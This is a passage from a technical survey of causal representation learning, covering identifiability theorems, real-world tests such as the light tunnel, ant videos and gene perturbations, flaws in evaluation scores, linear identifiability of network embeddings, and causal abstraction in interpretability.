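| Perpendicular influences on the data | Scrambled influences are usually not perpendicular | Not always enough alone |
| Discrete variables with sparse measurements | Few renamings fit the measurements | Variables up to relabelling, and the graph's equivalence class |

### Invariance without causality

Yao and colleagues prove that an encoder recovers a block of latent variables if it keeps all the information about the block and preserves a known invariance. They show that 30 published results follow from this theorem. For paired views, the invariant property is the variables' values. For interventions, it can be the distribution of every variable that is not downstream of the target. For time series, it is the distribution given the previous step. The theorem does not cover mechanism sparsity or the proofs that use auxiliary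 variables.

Some properties are too weak to separate a block of variables from the rest, because they also hold for outputs that include a variable from outside the block. Suppose we know only that temperature is above zero in two datasets. Temperature plus power may also be above zero in both, so this property cannot separate the two variables.

The theorem does not require the invariance to come from an intervention. Yao and colleagues demonstrated this with a simulated chain in which Z₁ affects Z₂ and Z₂ affects Z₃. They gave Z₂ a new distribution and cut its links to both neighbours, while Z₃ still depended on the value Z₂ would have had. No real intervention could do this, but the distributions of Z₁ and Z₃ stayed the same. They then trained an encoder to keep two outputs invariant. These outputs explained 86 per cent of the variance in Z₁ and 87 per cent in Z₃, but only about 7 per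 cent in Z₂.

The theorem is compatible with the proof by Bing and colleagues that perfect prediction of one target does not identify its causes. If exposure and age both affect an illness, they form one invariant block, and the encoder may still mix them. Separating them requires further invariances that divide the block. For example, if a second illness depends on age and diet, age is the only cause the two illnesses share. Some methods use several prediction tasks in this way.

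A corollary in Yao and colleagues' paper says that one soft intervention on each variable, in a known causal order, is enough to recover each variable up to a separate function. This is harder to accept as stated, because T′ = T − ½H has the same invariances as the temperature T, so that example does not meet the requirement that the property fail for outside variables. The corollary can hold only where something else rules out such mixtures, and the results of Squires and colleagues and of Ng and colleagues suggest that soft interventions do not rule them out in general.

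### Assumptions about unseen variables

All these theorems assume something about variables that nobody has observed. Von Kügelgen and colleagues, for example, assume that the number of latent variables is known and that every combination of their values is possible. The second assumption would fail if the room never froze while the heater was on full. An analyst who has only images cannot easily check this, because that requires knowing the heater's power and the room's temperature, which the encoder is supposed to find.

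Some assumptions have testable consequences. In the linear case, the number of latent variables can be determined from the data if there are more sensors than latent variables. An intervention on a single variable can also change Q only through two weighted sums of the readings. If the change involves more than two, the intervention affected several mechanisms. Squires and colleagues turn this into a statistical test. They also suggest that biologists could select treatments known to act on few targets.

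Estimating the variables from limited, noisy data may require even more knowledge. *Multi-Domain Empirical Bayes for Linearly-Mixed Causal Representations* (Wu, von Kügelgen and Blei, 2026) assumes that the mixing is linear, that the latent variables' influences on the data are perpendicular, and that the causal graph and the intervention targets are known. These assumptions are reasonable for studying estimation separately from identifiability, but they mean the analyst already knows much of the causal model.

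Other assumptions can be false with no sign of it in the data. Suppose the machine in the third environment is still affected by the heater, so that the temperature there is ½H plus independent noise. An analyst who assumes a perfect intervention will look for a quantity independent of the heater in that environment, and will find T − ½H instead of T. The resulting model fits all three environments exactly, so neither more data nor a test of fit would reveal the mistake. If the analyst then turned up the heater while holding this quantity steady, believing it was the temperature, the room would get warmer.

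## Do the recovery methods work on real systems and finite data?

The recovery theorems describe what one could learn from unlimited data if certain assumptions held. Researchers usually test the resulting methods on simulated data. They draw latent variables from a causal model, mix them with a function the theorem allows, and check whether the method recovers them.

Success in such a test shows that the program works and that the sample was large enough, neither of which follows from the theorem. But it is weak evidence that the method will work elsewhere, because the researchers made the assumptions true themselves. For example, a simulation in which a machine always sets a room's temperature perfectly cannot show what happens when the heater still affects the temperature. *Position* (2025) argues for more rigorous synthetic experiments and says that researchers have enough freedom in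 designing them to bias the results without noticing.

Real data are harder to use because they rarely include the true values of the latent variables. *CausalVerse* (2025) lists 11 benchmarks, including itself. Only two consist of real recordings, one of a light tunnel and one of ants, and only the light tunnel data include the true values.

### A test in a light tunnel

In *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System*, Gamella, Bing and Runge (2025) tested three recovery methods on this tunnel, a version of the one researchers had used to compare causal and non-causal predictors. They controlled five inputs: the brightness of a red, a green and a blue light, and the angles of two polarisers, filters that block more or less light depending on how they are turned. A camera photographed the result. The methods had to recover the inputs from the photographs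 and, in some cases, other sensor readings.

The physics is simple. Up to the point where the camera is overexposed, pixel brightness is roughly proportional to the light settings. The polarisers scale it by a factor proportional to

cos²(θ₁ − θ₂) + β₀

where θ₁ and θ₂ are their angles and β₀ is a small constant for light that leaks through. This factor depends only on the difference between the angles, but reflections from the polariser frames also show each angle separately. A network trained on labelled photographs could reliably recover all five inputs, so the photographs contain the necessary information.

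Gamella and colleagues drew the inputs from causal models that suited each method, so the physical system determined only the mixing function. They also repeated each test with a simulator that produced similar images and readings without noise. If a method succeeds on the simulator but fails in the tunnel, something in the real mixing is probably responsible. If it fails on both, real-world noise can't be the whole explanation.

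| Method | Score | Tunnel | Simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | Mean correlation with the inputs (ideally 1) | 0.29 | 0.89 |
| Contrastive | Errors in the causal graph (ideally 0) | 7.6 | 2.0 |
| CITRIS | Average R² with the matching input (ideally 1) | 0.09 | 0.12 |
| CITRIS | Highest R² with a wrong input (ideally 0) | 0.62 | 0.64 |

The contrastive method, by Simon Buchholz and others, uses an intervention on each latent variable and assumes that the mixing has no noise. With 10,000 images from each of six environments, it did fairly well on the simulator. In the tunnel it barely recovered the inputs, and five runs gave very different graphs. The tunnel's lights flicker 2,000 times a second, the camera adds its own noise, and the polarisers change how strong this noise is relative to the signal. Gamella and colleagues suggest that noise makes it hard for the method to detect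 the interventions.

CITRIS, the method for time series with known actions, failed about equally on both kinds of data. The original CITRIS experiments used the true variables to help choose among trained models. Gamella and colleagues left this step out because someone applying the method would not know those variables. It is still unclear why CITRIS failed.

The third method looks for what several views of a scene share. It recovered the three light settings from the photographs combined with readings of current and light intensity, even though the theory requires the readings to distinguish different settings and these do not always do so. But it failed at a task that seems easier, recovering a polariser's angle from the photographs combined with an almost perfect measurement of that angle. The part of the model that processed the measurement worked. The part that processed photographs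 missed the angle, although the same network could find it when trained with labels. The simulator again gave similar results.

Gamella and colleagues took care to rule out simple mistakes. They used the original code where possible, checked it on the kinds of simulated data in the original papers, searched over many training settings, and got help from the developers of the contrastive and multiview methods. They could not rule out that a different network design or more data would help. They tested only one method from each family, chosen partly because usable code was available, so other methods might do better.

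### What the scores measure

The mean correlation in the table is one of the field's most common scores. It pairs each true variable Zᵢ with a different output of the encoder, and uses the pairing that gives the highest average correlation, ignoring signs. With d variables,

score = (1/d) × the maximum, over all pairings, of Σᵢ |correlation between Zᵢ and its paired output|

A score of 1 is supposed to mean that each output is one of the variables, apart from its units. *Who Guards the Guardians?* (Joshi, Saulus and colleagues, 2026) shows that outputs can score 1 without meeting this condition, and can score below 1 when they do meet it.

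Suppose a heater's power and a room's temperature both have variance 1, and an encoder outputs 3 × power + 2 × temperature and 2 × power + 3 × temperature. If power and temperature are independent, the score is 0.83. If their correlation is 0.95, the same encoder scores 0.99, although it still mixes the two. Joshi and colleagues prove that the score of a typical linear mixture approaches 1 as the correlation does. This is a problem for causal representation learning, whose variables are usually correlated because they affect one another.

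Small samples also inflate the score. With many outputs and few examples, some output will match each variable fairly well by chance. In one setting, with half as many outputs as examples, an encoder that produced only random numbers scored 0.83. Joshi and colleagues consider the score unreliable once there is more than about one output for every ten examples.

A good representation can score badly if it uses several outputs for one variable. For example, an encoder might represent a polariser's angle by its sine and cosine, which together determine the angle, although neither correlates with it perfectly. In experiments with codes of this kind, the score was about 0.85 with two outputs per variable and 0.65 with ten, even though every variable was fully recoverable.

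The inputs in the light tunnel were correlated, which tends to raise the score, so the contrastive method's 0.89 on the simulator may overstate its performance. Its 0.29 in the real tunnel is harder to attribute to correlated inputs or too little data, because correlation would tend to raise that score too and the sample was large.

R², the share of a variable's variance that one can predict from the encoder's outputs, is much less sensitive to these problems. But it measures whether the information is present, not whether the encoder has separated the variables. *The Third Pillar of Causal Analysis?* demonstrates this with a simulated representation that should contain only the variable Z₁. Its authors then spoiled a copy by mixing in two related variables, Z₂ and Z₃:

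| Representation | R² for Z₁ | R² for Z₂ | R² for Z₃ | Mismatches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well trained | 0.998 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.12 |
| Z₂ and Z₃ mixed in | 0.94 | 0.54 | 0.66 | 2.00 |

Judged by R², the spoiled representation seems to contain less of Z₂ and Z₃ than the good one, when it actually contains more. The last column counts the wrong answers from a different check, which tests whether the representation still depends on each variable once the other variables are known. When the researchers used each representation to estimate a treatment effect, this count also tracked the error in the estimate, whereas R² did not. However, the check requires the true values of the variables, which people who need a recovery method usually don't have.

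### How many environments and samples?

An identifiability theorem can hold even if the method would need a trillion samples. Lee, Jin and Aragam (2026) work out in *Beyond identifiability* how quickly the errors shrink as the sample grows in a linear case. The data are X = BZ, without measurement noise, where B is an unknown matrix and the latent variables Z affect one another linearly. Each intervention environment holds several latent variables constant, and the analyst does not know which ones.

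The method works because a constant variable adds no variation to the data. Suppose there are six latent variables and four of these environments, and a different pair of environments holds each variable constant. If pressure is constant in the first and second environments, it is the only variable that varies in both the third and the fourth. The data from those two environments therefore share only one direction of variation, the column of B for pressure. The analyst can find the other columns the same way. The analyst works out which variables each environment held constant by counting how many directions each combination of environments shares.

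For this to work, every pair of variables needs one environment that holds the first constant but not the second, and another that does the reverse. The number of environments therefore needs to grow only with the logarithm of the number of variables. Thirteen well-chosen environments are enough for 1,000 variables, whereas intervening on one variable at a time could require 1,000 environments. To find the graph, the analyst also needs intervention-free data at two noise levels, and the ratio between the levels must differ from variable to variable.

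With a finite sample, the estimated directions never match exactly, so the method has to count those that nearly match. Lee and colleagues prove that the typical error in a column of B is then at most of the order of

√(r log(pn) / n)

where n is the total number of observations, p is the number of measurements in each, and r is the largest number of variables left free in any environment. Four times as much data therefore roughly halves the error. In the only earlier result of this kind that they know of, which covers interventions on single variables, halving the error takes about 16 times as much.

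Their guarantee for the graph is more demanding because it requires the weakest arrow to have a coefficient of at least the order of √(d² log(pn) / n), where d is the number of latent variables. With ten times as many latent variables, detecting an arrow of the same strength would require about 100 times as much data. These rates leave out constants, so a scientist can't use them to calculate how many samples a particular experiment needs.

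They also depend on measurements being free of noise. A noisy camera would make the data vary slightly in every direction in every environment, so holding a variable constant would not completely remove a direction of variation. Lee and colleagues note that their pattern of interventions suits experiments that alter several genes at once, but measurements of gene activity are also noisy.

### Estimating a treatment effect from videos of ants

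In scientific applications, researchers can sometimes check the answer to a causal question without knowing all the latent variables. For *Smoke and Mirrors in Causal Downstream Tasks*, Cadei, Lindorfer and colleagues (2024) put one of two randomly chosen kinds of microparticle on an ant and filmed how much two nestmates groomed it. Experts labelled 44 ten-minute videos, and the researchers used the difference in grooming between the two treatments as the true effect. They then trained 6,480 classifiers on part of the labels and used them to estimate the same effect.

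Some classifiers with a balanced accuracy above 95 per cent still got the treatment effect wrong by as much as 50 per cent. Suppose, for example, that ants groom in 30 per cent of frames under one treatment and 20 per cent under the other. A classifier that misses a sixth of the grooming under the first treatment and makes no other mistakes would give rates of 25 and 20 per cent. It would label 97.5 per cent of all frames correctly but halve the estimated effect, from 10 percentage points to 5.

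*The Third Pillar of Causal Analysis?* applies its check to the same videos. Once we know whether the ants are grooming, a good classifier's output should not depend on the treatment. Among classifiers that were more than 80 per cent accurate, those with no mismatches gave significantly less biased estimates than those with one.

Cadei and colleagues used ordinary image networks for all their classifiers because they found no causal representation learning method whose assumptions fitted the experiment. Methods based on interventions would require someone to control the grooming. Methods based on paired views would require pairs of frames known to show the same behaviour, and finding those pairs would require the labels that the method is supposed to replace. Most methods also assume continuous variables, whereas an ant is either grooming or not. One exception makes an assumption that the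 videos clearly violate, because ants are small and most pixels do not depend on what they are doing.

Yao and colleagues later improved the estimates by applying invariance more loosely. They treated each video as an environment and minimised

the sum over videos of Rₖ + λ × the variance of Rₖ across videos

where Rₖ is the classifier's error on video k. With λ = 0, which is ordinary training, the average bias was as large as the effect itself when most videos had no labels. With λ = 100, it fell to 20 per cent of the effect. Raising λ much further made the results worse, so someone has to choose it well. Selecting models by their estimated bias on a small labelled set worked reasonably, though in one of the two test settings the ordinary training loss was a slightly better guide.

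This is a clear improvement over a simple baseline on real data. It supports using invariance as a penalty during training, but it barely tests the recovery theorems, because the classifier learned from labels for the one latent variable that mattered.

### Predicting unseen gene perturbations

Biologists can raise or lower the activity of a chosen gene and measure how thousands of other genes respond. A demanding test of a model is to train it on changes to single genes and then have it predict what happens when two change together. *What Makes a Representation Good for Single-Cell Perturbation Prediction?* (2026) reports such a test for PerturbedVAE, a latent causal model. On 112 pairs of genes whose combined changes were not in the training data, its predictions had an average R² of 0.98 across all genes.

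How impressive this is depends on how well simple baselines do. One baseline predicts that nothing changes, which will also give a high R² across all genes if most genes barely respond. Another adds the effects of the two single changes.

Baselines like these are hard to beat. Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025), in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, tested seven deep-learning models against deliberately simple baselines, and none outperformed them. Five of the seven were foundation models, which are large networks pretrained on broad data.

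Miller and colleagues replied in *Deep Learning-Based Genetic Perturbation Models Do Outperform Uninformative Baselines on Well-Calibrated Metrics* that such conclusions come largely from flawed scores. Slides from EMBL (2025), a European molecular biology laboratory, also describe a problem with a popular score, the correlation between predicted and actual changes from untreated cells. Perturbed cells differ from untreated ones in some of the same ways whichever gene was altered, so a model can score well by predicting the average change every time. One remedy is to measure each change from the average perturbed cell instead.

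The choice of score can reverse a result. On data from melanoma cells, *MapPFN* (2026) reports that its model was better than the average and linear baselines at identifying which genes respond. But on two measures of how far the predictions were from the data, the model did worse than predicting no change.

Most of these models were not designed to recover causal variables. *Causal Representation Learning from Network Data* (2025) distinguishes that aim from predicting the outcome of a perturbation, which is the aim of many well-known genomic models. Their failures therefore do not count against the recovery theorems, but any latent causal model intended to predict perturbations should at least pass the tests they failed. Passing would not prove recovery, because a model can also predict well with mixtures of the true variables.

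### Immature methods or unrealistic assumptions?

The light tunnel provides the best evidence that the methods are immature. CITRIS and the multiview method had trouble even with noise-free simulated data, and the multiview method failed to recover angles that its own network could recover when trained with labels. These failures suggest that theory is not the only obstacle. Gamella and colleagues argue that researchers have focused too much on weakening the assumptions of theorems and too little on building reliable programs from existing theorems.

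Cadei and colleagues, though, could not find a method whose assumptions matched their experiment, so better programs would not have helped them. The contrastive method's failure in the tunnel also seems to be due to its assumptions, because its program worked fairly well until the mixing became noisy.

Outside the laboratory, the assumptions are probably the more serious obstacle. In the tunnel, the researchers chose the causal relations between the inputs and could intervene on each input exactly, which nobody can do with hospital patients or a country's households. Because the researchers set those relations themselves, even a perfect score in the tunnel would not test the assumptions about latent causal relations. Testing them would require a system whose hidden variables affect one another without the experimenter arranging it, but can still be measured directly to check the results.

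## Does a network's behaviour fix its internal representation?

Recovery methods train an encoder to find latent variables. Most large networks learn only to predict something, such as the next word of a text, and researchers look inside them for variables afterwards. Two networks can make the same predictions from different variables, because a later step can undo an earlier step's scrambling of the variables. But in many networks the last step is too simple to undo much scrambling.

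### Networks with the same predictions

These networks give each possible output y for an input x the probability

p(y given x) = exp(f(x) · g(y)) / Σ exp(f(x) · g(y′))

where the sum runs over all possible outputs y′. The embedding f(x) is a list of M numbers that the network computes from the input. The unembedding g(y) is a list of M numbers that the network stores for each output. Their inner product, f(x) · g(y), is the output's score. In a language model, x is the text so far and y is the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Ordinary image classifiers also have this form.

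Suppose a network continues weather reports with "sun", "rain" or "snow", and these words have the unembeddings (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1). If a report has the embedding (2, 1), the scores are 0, 2 and 1, and the probabilities are 9, 67 and 24 per cent. A second network might give the report the embedding (3, 1), the sum and difference of 2 and 1, and give the words the unembeddings (0, 0), (½, ½) and (½, −½). Its scores are also 0, 2 and 1, so its probabilities are the same.

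*On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* (Roeder, Metz and Kingma, 2020) proves that, under a condition on the outputs, linear changes like this are the only ones possible. If two models with the same M give the same probabilities for every input, there is an invertible matrix A such that f′(x) = A f(x).

The proof compares pairs of outputs. Dividing one probability by another cancels the sum in the formula, so

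log [p(rain given x) / p(sun given x)] = f(x) · (g(rain) − g(sun))

Both networks have the same log ratio for each pair of outputs, so each pair gives one linear equation connecting their embeddings. M pairs are enough to work out one embedding from the other if the M differences between unembeddings are linearly independent. This is the diversity condition, and it requires at least M + 1 outputs. The smallest version of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, has more than this minimum, with about 50,000 tokens and 768 numbers in each embedding.

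The theorem compares two networks, so it does not show that either embedding corresponds to anything in the weather. It also covers only the final embedding. A network could cube each number in an earlier layer and take the cube root in the next layer without changing its output. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, describe identifiability for earlier layers as an open problem.

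Roeder and colleagues compared four sizes of GPT-2 at the final layer and three earlier layers, using about 2,000 sentences. The models' final layers were much closer to being linearly related to each other than their earlier layers were. This fits the theorem but does not test it directly, because the four models have embeddings of different lengths and do not make identical predictions.

### Linear properties that equivalent models share

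In *All or None*, Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues (2025) drop the diversity condition and allow embeddings of different lengths. Suppose the weather network's embedding has a third number, but every unembedding has a zero in third place. The third number then never affects a score, so it could be anything, including the cube of the first. Marconato and colleagues prove that two models have the same output distribution if and only if an invertible linear map connects the parts of their representations that affect the scores.

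They use this result to ask which linear patterns must appear in every model with the same distribution. For example, let s be a text and q the question "Is the text written in English?" Suppose that in one model the embedding of the text followed by the question is a linear function of the embedding of the text alone, plus a constant:

f(s, q) = B f(s) + b

We can then work out the odds that the model will answer "yes" rather than "no" from the embedding of the text, using a linear probe, which is a linear classifier applied to a network's activations. If another model has f′ = A f, then

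f′(s, q) = A B A⁻¹ f′(s) + A b

This property is also linear, so either all the models with this distribution have it or none do, as long as it concerns only the parts of the representation that affect the scores.

A similar result holds for parallel directions. In many language models, the difference between the unembeddings of "easy" and "easiest" is roughly parallel to the difference between those of "lucky" and "luckiest". The parts of these differences that affect the scores are parallel exactly when the log ratio of p(easy) to p(easiest) is a fixed multiple of the log ratio of p(lucky) to p(luckiest) in every context. This condition depends only on the model's predictions, so every equivalent model shares the parallelism. The parallelism does not show that the model has a concept of superlatives, because the differences between meaningless strings could be parallel too.

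Equivalent models need not share any parallel directions outside that part, yet researchers often see parallel directions when they plot whole vectors. Marconato and colleagues suggest that either the diversity condition happens to hold in these models, or something about training or architecture favours some of the equivalent models over others.

### When predictions are only nearly equal

Two separately trained networks almost never give exactly the same probabilities. Nielsen and colleagues prove that two networks' embeddings can be far from linearly related even when the Kullback–Leibler divergence between their predictions is arbitrarily small.

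A version of their construction with four labels shows why. Suppose two image classifiers give every picture the embedding listed for its label:

| Label | First network | Second network |
|---|---|---|
| Truck | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Car | (0, 1) | (−1, 0) |
| Ship | (−1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Horse | (0, −1) | (0, −1) |

Each label's unembedding points in the same direction as its embedding but has length ρ. The second network swaps the embeddings of cars and ships. No linear map can turn the first network's embeddings into the second's, because the ship embedding is minus the truck embedding in the first network, and a linear map would preserve that relation, which the swap breaks.

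For a picture of a truck, the first network's scores for truck, car, ship and horse are ρ, 0, −ρ and 0, while the second's are ρ, −ρ, 0 and 0. If ρ is 10, both networks give "truck" a probability above 99.99 per cent, and the divergence between their predictions is 0.00045. If ρ is 5, the divergence is 0.033. As ρ grows, the divergence approaches zero, but the embeddings stay the same.

The networks differ only in the probabilities they assign to very unlikely labels. In the first, "car" is about 22,000 times as probable as "ship", and the second reverses this ratio. The difference adds little to the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which weights each label's contribution by its probability. But the proof of linear identifiability relies on log ratios, and the log ratio of car to ship is 10 in the first network and −10 in the second.

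In a simulation, Nielsen and colleagues increased the length of the unembeddings from 3 to 18. The divergence fell from 0.89 to 0.0001, but the mean canonical correlation between the embeddings, which is 1 if they are linearly related, never rose above 0.001. Nielsen and colleagues also prove that two networks can both get arbitrarily close to a perfect training loss without having linearly related embeddings.

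Something similar happened when Nielsen and colleagues trained classifiers with two-dimensional embeddings on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Two runs had almost the same test loss (1.19 and 1.18), but trucks lay between automobiles and ships in one embedding and between automobiles and horses in the other. The mean canonical correlation between the embeddings was 0.55. However, the divergence between the two networks was about 1.1, so their predictions were not nearly identical. The result therefore shows only that networks with similar losses can have different embeddings. Two dimensions are also very few for ten classes.

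### Distances that do guarantee similarity

Nielsen and colleagues then define a stricter distance between predictions. For each label, they rescale both models' log probabilities, subtract one from the other, and measure how much the difference varies across inputs. They do the same for each input across labels, and the distance is essentially the largest of these values. They also measure how different the models' embeddings are, with zero meaning that the embeddings match up to rotation and rescaling. If the distance between predictions is at most ε, the difference between embeddings is at most 2Mε.

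Since this measure cannot usefully exceed 1, the guarantee is informative only if ε is below 1/(2M). This threshold is 0.25 for a two-dimensional embedding and about 0.0007 for one with 768 dimensions. The two CIFAR-10 networks were 1.55 apart, so the guarantee did not apply to them.

Nielsen and colleagues trained 20 networks on simulated data at each of five widths, from 16 to 256 units per layer, and kept those with an accuracy above 90 per cent. Wider networks were closer to one another by this distance and had more similar embeddings. The representations of larger networks may therefore be more similar than they would be in the worst case, although these networks were small and had two-dimensional embeddings.

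Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, use a simpler distance. They shift each model's scores so that they average zero for every input, and then define

d² = the average over inputs of Σ (u(y) − u′(y))²

where u(y) and u′(y) are the two models' scores for output y, and the sum runs over all outputs. In the example with trucks, the scores for "car" and "ship" each differ by 10, so d is √200, or about 14, even though the divergence is only 0.00045. They prove that

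mean canonical correlation ≥ 1 − d²/(Mμ)

where μ is the M-th largest variance among the independent directions in which one model's scores vary. A small d therefore guarantees that the embeddings are nearly linearly related, unless the scores hardly vary in one of the M directions.

A small Kullback–Leibler divergence can guarantee this too, if both models give every output a probability of at least τ. Then d² is at most 4(log τ)²/τ times the divergence. But for a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, τ cannot be more than 1/50,000, which makes this factor at least 23 million. The guarantee is therefore useful only if the divergence between the two language models is extremely small.

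This matters for distillation, in which a student network is trained to imitate a teacher, usually by minimising the Kullback–Leibler divergence. In the 2026 experiments, one teacher classified pictures of birds and also represented attributes such as crest colour. Students trained in the usual way matched or beat the teacher at naming the class, but a linear probe on their embeddings identified the attributes only slightly more often than the 3 per cent expected by chance. For students trained to match the teacher's scores, the probe's best accuracy was 17 percentage points below its accuracy on the teacher. These students also had a smaller divergence from the teacher, so some of their advantage may come from more successful training.

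### When embeddings match latent variables

To connect an embedding to the world, we need assumptions about how the world produced the data. *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need To Invert the Data Generating Process* (Reizinger, Bizeul and colleagues, 2024) assumes that the latent variables behind each image form a point z on a sphere. Each class c has a point v_c on the sphere, and the latent points for images of that class cluster around it with a density proportional to exp(κ v_c · z), where κ sets how tight the cluster is. An invertible mixing function turns z into the image.

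If the classes are equally common, Bayes' rule gives

p(c given z) = exp(κ v_c · z) / Σ exp(κ v_c′ · z)

This has the same form as the networks' formula, with z as the embedding and κv_c as the unembedding, so the process that generated the data belongs to the model family. A classifier that predicts perfectly has the same output distribution as that process, so by linear identifiability its embedding must be a linear function of z. Reizinger and colleagues prove this for classifiers that reach the global minimum of cross-entropy, the standard classification loss.

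Bing and colleagues showed that predicting one numerical target may constrain only one direction in the latent space. A label with many classes constrains more, because each class after the first adds another log ratio. But the classes have to differ in every latent direction to constrain all of them. For example, if cars and trucks were equally likely to appear anywhere in a picture, a perfect classifier could ignore position.

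In simulations that met the assumptions, a linear function of the embedding explained 99.8 per cent of the variance in five latent variables, but only 82 per cent of the variance in 20. With five latent variables and much tighter clusters, it explained 66 per cent.

The researchers also trained networks to classify objects in standard image datasets, then tried to read off other properties with a linear function. In one dataset of real photographs, the correlation between the predicted and true horizontal position rose from 0.14 using raw pixels to 0.83 using a trained network. The theorem probably does not explain this improvement. These datasets are mostly built by combining every object with every position, so the class carries no information about position, and the networks seem to have kept more information than classification required.

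### Next-token prediction and concepts

Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *I Predict Therefore I Am*, propose a similar account of language models. They assume that discrete latent concepts, such as topic, language or sentiment, generate both the text so far and the next token. The concepts may affect one another in any way, and the text and the next token are independent given the concepts. Under further conditions,

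f(x) ≈ A [log p(c₁ given x), …, log p(cₙ given x)] + b

where c₁ to cₙ are all the possible combinations of concept values, and A and b are constant. With ten yes-or-no concepts there are 1,024 combinations.

On this account, the embedding contains information about how probable each combination of concepts is given the text, rather than the concepts themselves. If two texts differ only in whether they are English or French, the difference between their embeddings depends on how much the log probabilities of the two languages change. This would explain why a linear probe can detect the language, and why adding a suitable vector to the embedding can change the language.

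The conditions are demanding. Besides diversity, the text and the next token together must almost determine all the concepts, and enough tokens to satisfy the diversity condition must give almost the same information about the concepts. Liu and colleagues find this plausible because each concept can produce many different tokens. But a single token can also give a lot of information, as when "Roma" instead of "Rome" is strong evidence that a text is in Italian.

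Liu and colleagues tested a consequence of the theorem using 27 sets of word pairs, each set differing in one concept. For each concept, they compared the typical difference between the paired words' embeddings with the weights of a linear probe trained on the same words. In models from the Llama and Pythia families, each probe aligned with its own concept's difference and hardly at all with the others. This is weak evidence for the theorem, because a probe trained to separate two groups of words tends to point from one group to the other anyway, and unrelated directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are usually almost perpendicular.

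*Concept Component Analysis* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) gives a version in which the embedding is approximately a linear mixture of the log probabilities of individual concepts. This version assumes that the text alone almost determines the concepts, which is hard to believe when the text has only just begun. It also does not establish how to separate the concepts. If there are more concepts than dimensions, many different mixtures give the same embedding. The method therefore assumes that only a few concepts are active in any text, much as sparse autoencoders do with features. So next-token prediction alone would not identify the concepts, even if all the theorem's conditions held.

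### What robust agents must have learned

A network's behaviour in many environments could reveal more than its behaviour in one. In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) consider an agent that makes a decision after an intervention changes some variables in its surroundings. Its regret is the expected utility of the best possible policy minus that of its own policy. They prove that if the agent has zero regret after every intervention in a large class, its policies almost always determine the causal graph and the probabilities of all the variables that affect its utility.

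Suppose an agent decides each morning whether to carry an umbrella, without looking outside. Compared with leaving the umbrella at home, carrying it gains 1 if it rains and loses 1 if it doesn't. Someone makes it rain with probability q, otherwise leaves the weather alone, and tells the agent the value of q. If it naturally rains on 20 per cent of days, the chance of rain is q + 0.2(1 − q). The agent should start carrying the umbrella when this reaches one half, at q = 0.375. An observer who sees the agent switch at 0.375 can work out that the natural chance of rain is 20 per cent. By intervening on other variables, such as cloud cover, the observer can also learn which ones affect rain.

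Real agents make mistakes, so Richens and Everitt also prove an approximate version. If the regret is small, the errors in the recovered probabilities are at most roughly proportional to it, although weak arrows may be missing from the recovered graph. Conversely, anyone with an approximately correct causal model can work out low-regret policies.

The theorems do not cover decisions that affect the environment, which excludes most of what a robot does. They also assume a fixed set of variables that includes all common causes, with interventions acting on those variables. An agent that adapts to changes in exposure and symptoms reveals a causal model of exposure and symptoms, but the theorem gives no reason to prefer these variables to their sum and difference. Richens and Everitt say their result supports causal representation learning. It gives a reason to want a causal model, but no method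 for finding the variables in raw data.

The result also does not show where in the agent the causal model is, or whether any one part of the agent represents it. An agent with a table listing the best decision for every value of q would pass the umbrella test perfectly. An observer could work out the chance of rain from its decisions, even though no entry in the table stands for rain.

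## Can a causal variable be located uniquely inside a network?

An agent's decisions can reveal a causal model without showing which part of the agent, if any, represents it. With a neural network, researchers can also read every activation, set it to any value, and rerun the same input as often as they like. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) compares this to having unlimited experimental access to a brain. This access removes some of the usual obstacles to causal inference. For example, a network has no hidden common causes, because researchers can inspect every step of its computation.

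A network's activations are not labeled with the concepts they represent. A language model may have thousands of activations in each layer, and one neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts. Like an analyst working from the pixels of photographs, someone looking for where the model represents the sentiment of a text has all the numbers but still has to identify the variables.

### Comparing a network with an algorithm

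One approach is to guess a simple algorithm that the network might be using, write it as a structural causal model, and check whether matching interventions on the algorithm and the network have matching effects. If they do, the mapping from the network to the algorithm is called a causal abstraction. This builds on the consistency condition that Rubenstein and colleagues proposed for coarse and fine models.

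Geiger and colleagues give the example of a task that psychologists use to test abstract reasoning in children and animals. The subject sees two pairs of symbols, and the right answer is yes if the symbols match in both pairs or in neither. A natural algorithm for this task has two intermediate variables. B₁ records whether the symbols in the first pair are the same, and B₂ does this for the second pair. The algorithm answers yes if B₁ equals B₂.

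Geiger and colleagues also build a network for this task by hand. In a simplified version, the symbols x₁ to x₄ are each 0 or 1, and the first layer has four neurons:

h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂), h₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁)

h₃ = max(0, x₃ − x₄), h₄ = max(0, x₄ − x₃)

The later layers compute y = |(h₁ + h₂) − (h₃ + h₄)|, and the network answers yes if y is 0.

An alignment map matches parts of a network's activations to variables of the algorithm. Here h₁ and h₂ together stand for B₁, because both are 0 when the first two symbols match and one is 1 when those symbols differ. Similarly, h₃ and h₄ stand for B₂.

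We can test this alignment with an interchange intervention. We run the network on a base input and a source input, copy the activations that stand for B₁ from the source run into the base run, and let the network finish:

| | Base | Source | Base after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symbols | 1, 1, 0, 1 | 0, 1, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 0, 1 |
| h₁, h₂, h₃, h₄ | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0, 1, 0, 0 | 0, 1, 0, 1 |
| B₁, B₂ | same, different | different, same | different, different |
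| Network's answer | no | no | yes |

The algorithm also gives yes when B₁ and B₂ are both "different", so the network and the algorithm agree. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps in which they agree. It is 100 per cent for this alignment. It would be 66 per cent over all pairs of inputs if we aligned B₁ with h₁ alone, and 50 per cent if we aligned it with a neuron that had no effect on the answer.

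### Variables spread over several neurons

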